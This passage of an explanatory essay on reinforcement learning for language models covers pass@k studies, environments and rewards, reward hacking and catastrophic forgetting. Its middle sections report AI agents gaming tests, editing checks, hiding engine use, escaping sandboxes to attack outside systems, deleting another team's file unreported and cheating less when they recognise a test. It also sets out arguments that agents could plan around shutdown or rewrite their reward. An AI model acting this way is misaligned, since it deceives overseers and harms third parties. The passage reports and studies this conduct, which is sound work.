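A model that receives so few bits might only be learning to choose more reliably among things it can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance within 256 attempts.

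Suppose a base model, which has had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, succeeds 1% of the time on each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt has risen from 1% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

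| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared other base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, coding and image interpretation. The further-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when given enough attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The further-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

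Some of these successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's solutions to the hardest ones it had solved. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

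Training on solutions from a stronger model did increase the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models more efficient without giving them new kinds of reasoning. They left open whether much longer training would change this. They also suggested that agents might discover more through repeated interaction with an environment, citing Silver and Sutton's essay.

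Later experiments partly support them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In a separate run, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, but 2,000 further training steps modestly improved the model's reasoning.

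Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that improve a model's answers. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%.

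Even making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. But making the base model favour its most likely answers more strongly didn't reproduce the improvement. So reinforcement learning had changed few decisions, but had changed them to ones the base model would not usually have made.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm that learns from rewards can improve a base model that can't produce any correct answers. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can only make a model better at choosing among the answers it already produces.

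That conclusion is too strong for long tasks. Language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so a model could in principle produce almost any answer. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. But it would solve a two-step problem once in 100 attempts, often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raised its success at each step to 90%, it would solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time. Learning only to choose better at each step would let it solve a problem that had been out of reach.

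Experiments with combined skills show when this works:

- In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. After reinforcement learning, they could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three from 40% to 69%.
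- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples didn't improve, although an earlier study had found that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations.
- *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that mastered two skills separately but usually failed when a problem needed both. They scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

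Developers may do better to train models on tasks that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that this also improves the individual skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

When a model never solves a problem, a little help can give it something to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what each could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed each model worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement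 learning.

This shows that training can extend a model's limits, but some of the new information came from the teacher's solutions. A frontier model has no stronger teacher, so it would need another source, such as search, easier versions of the problem or help from people.

### The mathematical results of late 2026

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters and problems whose answers people already knew. Much stronger models have since proved results that were new to everyone.

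On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

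On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. A bounded linear operator transforms such a space without stretching any vector by more than a fixed factor. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (of the usual, separable kind) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the Lean proof passed three separate checkers and that its formal statement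 matches the original problem.

The mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 earlier AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in the literature, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). But no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have repeated a published proof.

AI systems that start from human text can therefore go beyond existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics, though the work on the Riemann hypothesis had a mathematician's guidance. This contradicts the stronger form of Silver and Sutton's second premise if that premise covers every model that begins by imitating people. It doesn't test the premise for models trained only by imitation, because Claude's training also includes reinforcement learning.

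The proofs also don't settle the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds. To settle it, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, guidance and computation, then see whether it ever found the same arguments. Even if it failed a million times, it might succeed with many more attempts. The proofs also don't show how efficiently Claude learned from each reward. And mathematics has an advantage over most other work, because a program such as Lean can check every step without a person's help.

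## Where the experience and the rewards would come from

Outside mathematics, most work has no checker as easy to run and as reliable as Lean. Developers have to build or find an environment that responds to the agent's actions and a way to score the result. Both are much easier to get in some fields than in others.

### Games, simulators and proof checkers

Games can provide practically unlimited experience because the rules are free to copy, a game can take seconds, and the rules determine who won. But an agent that only plays chess will mostly learn about chess, no matter how long it plays.

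Simulators can cover more of the world, but they are only as accurate as engineers make them. An agent that practises for millions of episodes has many chances to find the simulator's errors. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report by Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an agent that practised walking in simulated physics. It found a software glitch that let it move without taking steps. More episodes in that simulator would have made the agent better at using the glitch rather than at walking.

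Proof checkers rarely make mistakes, but they can only check statements in a formal language, and AlphaProof eventually used up most of the formal problems it had. Lean also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving, so an agent rewarded only for correct proofs could keep proving trivial statements such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6.

### Environments for computer work

For programming and office work, developers build task environments. One might contain a faulty program, an instruction to repair it and a set of tests. The agent reads the files, changes the code and runs it. When the agent finishes, the tests run, and it gets a reward of 1 if they pass.

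These environments take a lot of skilled work to build. Patel and AJ explain that an environment has to respond quickly, so that the agent doesn't spend much of each episode waiting, and has to survive crashes. It also has to stop the agent from escaping or overloading the machine. Web tasks are especially troublesome because many sites try to block automated visitors.

Good questions are scarce too. One stage of reinforcement learning for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers, but each question had to be new to the model and as difficult as possible while still within its ability, and together they had to cover many subjects. AI companies hire people with science doctorates to write questions like these.

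Language models can now do much of the work of building environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a system that generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database. A program can check the database to determine whether an agent completed a task, such as cancelling an order. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests, and a third describes the problem. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents break working software to create faults.

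The variety of environments matters as well as the number of problems. In experiments for *ReSyn* (2026), models improved substantially when they trained on more kinds of environment, even though the total number of problems stayed the same. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a project with 400 environments, each of which gets harder once the model solves more than 90% of its problems. In that project, too, performance improved with the number of environments.

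In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one language model set and solve short programming problems. Running the program provides the correct answer. The model's reward for setting a problem is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or 0 if none do. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it always solves earns 0. The problems therefore tend to get harder as the model improves, as Silver and Sutton's third premise requires. But the model had already learned to program from human text, and the researchers chose the kinds of problem it could set.

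Generated environments can contain mistakes. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses an environment only if a reference solution passes its tests. This removes impossible tasks, but wrong solutions can still pass. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the only test uses the list 3, 1, 2. A correct program passes, but so does one that always prints 1, 2, 3.

These methods work best for code, databases and puzzles. A good environment for negotiating a lease would be much harder to generate, because the agent's reward would depend on how realistically the simulated landlord behaved.

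### Users, robots and laboratories

A popular assistant gets a great deal of experience from its users. Patel and AJ consider records of user behaviour the most important dataset. But these records often omit the consequences of the assistant's advice. Someone who asks about a sore knee may rate the answer immediately and never report whether the knee got better.

This kind of rating is a judgement made in advance, which Silver and Sutton want to replace. It can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Patel and AJ attribute the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

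Data on consequences would be more useful but also more private. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would need months of information about someone's sleep, diet and heart rate. A company could give it more to learn from than one person's data by pooling the records of a million users, but the company would need their permission, and a network can memorise personal details and later reveal them to strangers. Some systems already learn from user feedback (see "Where lessons are stored").

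Robots can gather experience from the physical world, but slowly. A robotic arm that takes 30 seconds to pick up an object and put it back can make 2,880 attempts a day. A thousand arms could make almost 3 million, but somebody would have to buy, supervise and repair them. Laboratories have similar costs, and many experiments take days or weeks however well the agent plans them.

### A one-minute test and a one-year outcome

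Suppose one agent repairs software and can test each repair in a minute. Another recommends medical treatments and must wait a year to learn whether a patient has recovered. Ignoring the time they take to think and act, the agents would get the following results.

| | One-minute software test | One-year clinical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Results per year with one copy | 525,600 | 1 |
| Results per year with 10,000 copies | About 5.3 billion | 10,000 |
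| Times per year the agent can use one result to plan the next attempt | 525,600 | 1 |

Parallel copies increase the number of results, but not the number of times the agent can try something, learn from it and try again.

More results are still valuable. Suppose 50% of patients recover with the usual treatment and 55% with a new one. With 100 patients on each treatment, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide the 5-point improvement. With 5,000 on each, chance typically produces a difference of about 1 point, so the agent could detect the improvement in a single year.

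Copies help much less when each decision depends on the result of the last. Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions with four options each, and the best option at each stage depends on the earlier choices. An agent that compared four options a year would need ten years and 40 groups of patients. To finish in one year, it would have to test every combination at once, on 4¹⁰ (more than a million) groups. By contrast, four copies of the software agent could work through ten such decisions in ten minutes.

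The medical agent could start a new group of patients every day. After the first year it would get results daily, but always for choices it had made a year earlier, when it knew less.

The agent could also use a faster measurement, such as blood pressure after a month, and learn 12 times a year. But a drug can lower blood pressure without helping patients live longer, so the agent might learn to improve the measurement without improving anyone's health.

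*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people should try to shorten such delays instead of treating them as fixed. Clinical trials take years partly because of regulation, and the paper suggests looking at what prevents more testing by computer simulation. Reforms could remove some of the delay, but a trial that measures patients' health after a year must still run for at least a year.

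Experience is therefore practically unlimited for software that a program can test quickly. In medicine, and wherever else results take months, it isn't.

### Two levels of reward

Silver and Sutton expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once agents can observe the world. They list dozens, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and pain. The problem is turning these measurements into a reward for what a particular user wants. Their scheme has two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase a reward that a second network calculates from the measurements. At the upper level, that network is adjusted based on the user's reported satisfaction.

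For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might at first give 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. Suppose the agent recommends a late walk that adds 4,000 steps but loses the user two hours of sleep. The reward changes by 4 − 2 = 2 points, so the agent recommends more late walks. The user gets tired and complains. The training algorithm then raises the value of an hour's sleep to 3 points. The same walk now changes the reward by 4 − 6 = −2 points, and the agent learns to stop recommending it.

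A device that takes a measurement every minute would record 10,080 measurements a week, while the user might give only one rating. The agent can therefore do most of its learning without asking anyone.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that future AI will probably depend much more on reinforcement learning. But he thinks this scheme would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die, and that cooperate only while it benefits them.

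His main objection is that a capable agent can increase a measurement in ways that nobody wants. It could raise the user's step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the goal were to learn Spanish, it could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

Byrnes argues that the upper level doesn't help either, because it only chooses among rewards built from such measurements. He imagines a network that can combine 100 of them in any proportion. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing between them more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

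Even a good reward might not be enough. The kind of agent Byrnes has in mind plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and this estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Experience normally corrects such errors, but the correction comes too late if the agent's plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

In response to this kind of worry, Silver and Sutton's essay argues that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. Their example is a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips. They say that under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened, much as people change a target when they notice someone gaming it. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

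Byrnes accepts that developers can now fix an agent by watching what it does, turning it off if it misbehaves, changing something and training it again. He expects this to work for some time and then fail, perhaps catastrophically, once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Such an agent might behave well until its developers could no longer turn it off.

Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes mostly about whether people will still be able to correct agents that are much more capable than today's. Byrnes gives persuasive examples of rewards that go wrong, but he doesn't prove that every possible combination of rewards would. Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, and they don't explain why a capable agent would let people correct it.

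Slow consequences make correction harder even if the agent doesn't resist. The tired walker complains within days, but if bad medical advice took a year to cause harm, the agent could give it to many people before anyone had a reason to change the reward.

One possible safeguard is to reward the agent only for short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the ability to make long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of a stream of experience.

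Byrnes exempts the language models of 2025 from this argument because they got most of their behaviour from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects the problem to return in later systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. Developers have partly avoided this by having one language model score another's answers against written instructions. Byrnes doubts that a learned judge would stop agents from gaming their rewards, though it might change how they do it.

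### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Agents already earn rewards in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. Patel and AJ describe a robotic arm that had to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the program.

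Training can strengthen a model's habit of cheating, particularly on difficult tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and is never caught. If half of its honest attempts succeed, cheating accounts for about 2% of the attempts that earn a reward. If only one honest attempt in a thousand succeeds, cheating accounts for about 91%, so the model mostly learns to cheat.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may also teach models a more general habit of working out what the grader scores highly, because this earns rewards in almost any environment. It cites earlier research in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as training went on.

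The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some attempts. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

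In one case, a mistake by the testers had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends heavily on how its developers train it. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic made Claude 4 cheat much less by improving its environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model.

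In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures and describes the test. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

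| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

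The figures also don't measure how often these models cheat in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and aren't designed as tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. This mention made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, but it suggests a low rate could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

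Some apparent cheating may result from misunderstood instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, and it didn't use the engine in any of five further games.

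An average rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.

Gray Swan also does not measure how often the models cheated during training. That rate would better show whether their environments rewarded the right behaviour, because a developer may have trained a model on flawed environments and then removed most of the resulting habits before release.

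Undetected cheating is a problem for every such test. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by building shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. This doesn't help catch an agent that finds a different shortcut.

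### Work that no program can check

Even an honest agent needs a way to learn which results are good. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The evaluation organisation METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR had earlier found that the length of tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four months. But when it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical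 arguments.

METR's results show that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Reinforcement learning may explain much of this gap, because developers can use it most easily when a program can quickly confirm success. A single set of results can't show whether the gap is growing.

Developers can train models on some of these tasks with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A second language model scores each answer against the list. Patel and AJ describe how OpenAI had more than 260 doctors write rubrics for health questions. A rubric on chest pain, for example, might award points for asking how long the pain has lasted and for recommending emergency care.

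Patel and AJ expect rubrics to make reinforcement learning possible in many new fields, partly because better models will also be better judges. But a rubric still reflects what experts judged to be good beforehand, so an agent that discovered a better treatment than they knew about might score badly.

Real-world consequences can serve as rewards when they are quick and easy to measure. For much other work, developers still depend on human opinion, even when a language model does the scoring.

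### Learning after release

Developers normally test a model before release, and the results apply only to the version they tested. A model that keeps learning could cheat in 0.8% of runs one month and far more often the next.

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that the team's checker had accepted a teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

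The effect carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

If many parallel copies share what they learn, a useful discovery by one can quickly help all the others, but a dishonest shortcut can spread in the same way. The problem might last longer if the copies learn through changes to their weights. Faisal reports that, in research published by Anthropic in August 2026, models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

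Researchers have begun to test for such changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines what it calls the "mis-evolution" of agents that add to their own memory and tools.

Silver and Sutton point out that a fixed system can also become unsafe because the world changes. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to broken equipment or a pandemic, and could notice when its behaviour upsets people. But they accept that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act independently for long periods.

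A developer can keep some control by releasing what the system learns in batches. The released version stays fixed while a copy trains on the new experience. The developer tests the copy and, if the results are good, releases it and keeps the old version as a backup. This delays learning, and it would be very expensive if every user had an assistant that learned separately, since a million users would mean a million versions to test.

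Regulators have considered a similar problem with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to an AI device and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes that follow an approved plan don't need a new application. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that keeps learning changes in ways the provider specified in the first assessment. These rules work much better for a scanner that gradually improves at finding tumours than for an agent that discovers new strategies, because nobody can describe those strategies in advance.

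Developers would therefore also have to monitor agents in use. AISI can often detect cheating by combining an automated monitor with human review, but warns that this may become less effective as models get more capable.

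## Catastrophic forgetting

An agent that keeps learning after release can suffer catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a network trains on something new. For example, a language model that trains on Korean text for a while can get worse at English, even though nothing in the Korean text contradicts what it knew.

Catastrophic forgetting mainly affects continual learning, but it can also affect a game-playing agent, because the agent's training data change as it improves. The Oware networks described earlier lost some of their ability to evaluate openings, even though they played the same game throughout.

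### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the output should be 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the output should be 0. The weights (1, 1) solve task A.

The network now trains only on task B. At each step, the training algorithm subtracts half the error times the input from each weight. Since x₂ is 0 in task B, w₂ never changes, while w₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and eventually almost to 0. The weights (0, 1) solve task B, but the output for task A is now 1 instead of 2.

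The network could have learned both tasks, because the weights (0, 2) solve both. Interleaving the tasks finds this solution:

1. A step on task B changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1).
2. The output for task A is now 1.5, which is 0.5 too low. A step on task A adds 0.25 to each weight, giving (0.75, 1.25).
3. Another step on each task gives about (0.56, 1.44).
4. After ten such rounds, the weights are about (0.06, 1.94).

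So a network can forget even when it has enough capacity for all its tasks. Forgetting can also result from a lack of capacity. If a task C requires an output of 1 for the input (0, 1), then w₂ has to be 1, and no pair of weights solves all three tasks, even if training interleaves them.

### From sums to transfer scores

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. As Robert French describes in his 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they taught a network 17 sums that included the number 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. When they then trained it on sums that included the number 2, it quickly lost the ability to answer the first set.

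People forget more gradually than networks do in a similar situation. In an older experiment, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then gradually forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen suspected that a network could avoid catastrophic forgetting only by training on everything together, which is not how people usually learn.

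Researchers now often measure forgetting with two scores from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). A network learns T tasks in order, and R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j just after it learns task i. The accuracy of an untrained network on task i is b(i).

- Backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over all tasks except the last. It measures how later learning changed performance on earlier tasks, so a large negative score means catastrophic forgetting.
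- Forward transfer is the average of R(i − 1, i) − b(i) over all tasks except the first. It measures how much earlier learning helps with a task the network hasn't trained on yet.

In the following invented example, an untrained network scores 10% on every task.

| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| After learning task 2 | 70% | 92% | 20% |
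| After learning task 3 | 60% | 80% | 94% |

Accuracy fell by 30 points on task 1 and 12 points on task 2, so backward transfer averages −21 points. Before training on tasks 2 and 3, the network already scored 20 and 10 points higher on them than an untrained network, so forward transfer averages +15 points.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer differently, comparing the network's accuracy just after learning a task with that of a separate network trained only on that task. If separate networks scored 92% on task 2 and 90% on task 3, forward transfer in the example would be only +2 points.

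### Replay

Replay mixes old data, or reconstructions of it, into training on new data. Interleaving tasks A and B is a simple form of replay, and the brain seems to do something similar during sleep.

Replaying a small sample of old data during training reduces forgetting but may not prevent it. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports tests in which a network learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a few classes at a time. Without replay, backward transfer (the change in accuracy on earlier classes after learning later ones) was −96 points. With replay of 500 stored photographs, 1% of the training set, it was −45. When the network was told which group of classes each photograph came from, replay improved backward transfer from −46 to −4 points.

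Replay also worked well in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, a small study of language models by Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026). They trained a model with 2 billion parameters to turn an operator's written instructions into settings for a computer network, and scored each result by how much it improved on the default settings. Without replay, the model lost 23% to 26% of its earlier improvement when it learned new kinds of instruction, and 67% to 70% when conditions such as prices changed but the wording of the instructions didn't. With replay of stored examples, it lost at most 7%.

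A language model can also write its own replay data, which is useful when the original data are secret or lost. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the model and use it to generate text. While training the model on new data, they penalize changes to its predictions on the generated text.

The researchers first tested self-generated replay on a model with 2 million parameters, which learned four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. Ordinary training on each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on earlier ones. With self-generated replay, the model forgot nothing. They then trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, and self-generated replay worked about as well as replaying the original data.

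The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose training data are not public. When prompted with only the marker that begins a text, the model wrote passages that resembled its pretraining data, including a report of a medical trial and the start of a Python program. Replaying such passages let it learn Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with almost no drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

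Self-generated replay shares some of the conditions that lead to model collapse, since the model trains on its own text. Facts that rarely appear in this text get little protection from forgetting, and small errors could build up if each new version of the model learned from text written by the previous one. Four tasks are too few to rule this out for an agent that learns for years.

Replay also takes computation. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues used one batch of replayed text for every batch of new text, which roughly doubles the work per step. But replay let the model take larger steps without forgetting, so it could learn the new material in fewer steps.

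### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need to store old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a way to slow down learning in the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. After learning task A, a network learns task B by minimising

L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on task A rises when that weight changes, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that are more important to task A.

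Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on an agent that played ten Atari games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the agent's total stayed below 1 out of 10 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time, whereas with EWC it learned several. The agent also had a few parameters reserved for each game and a separate system for recognising which game it was playing.

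The two-weight network shows a weakness of this method. Both weights are equally important for task A, so if the loss is half the squared error, both values of F are 1. With λ = 1, the weights that minimise L are (0.5, 1). The output is then 1.5 for task A and 0.5 for task B, so the network gets both wrong. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other. EWC can't find (0, 2) because it treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how increasing w₂ can make up for decreasing w₁. Tracking every pair of weights would solve this, but a network with a trillion parameters has about 5 × 10²³ pairs.

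Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the original experiments in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes a network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared EWC with their own method, which stores examples from earlier tasks. If an update would increase the loss on any earlier task's examples, the method changes the update just enough to prevent this. This requires calculating a separate adjustment for every earlier task at every step.

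In one test, a network learned 20 tasks in turn. Each task had 1,000 training examples and involved recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The table gives the final average accuracy, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Training method | 1 pass through each task's data | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, with no protection | 53% (−8 points) | 43% (−40 points) |
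| EWC | 55% (−19 points) | 61% (−11 points) |
| Stored examples | 86% (+5 points) | 89% (−2 points) |
| All tasks shuffled together | 83% | 89% |

Without protection against forgetting, more training on each task made the network worse overall. Replaying stored examples worked as well as shuffling all the data together, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was much less effective.

### Added modules and sparse updates

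Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added module, which they can remove to restore the original model exactly. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 in total.

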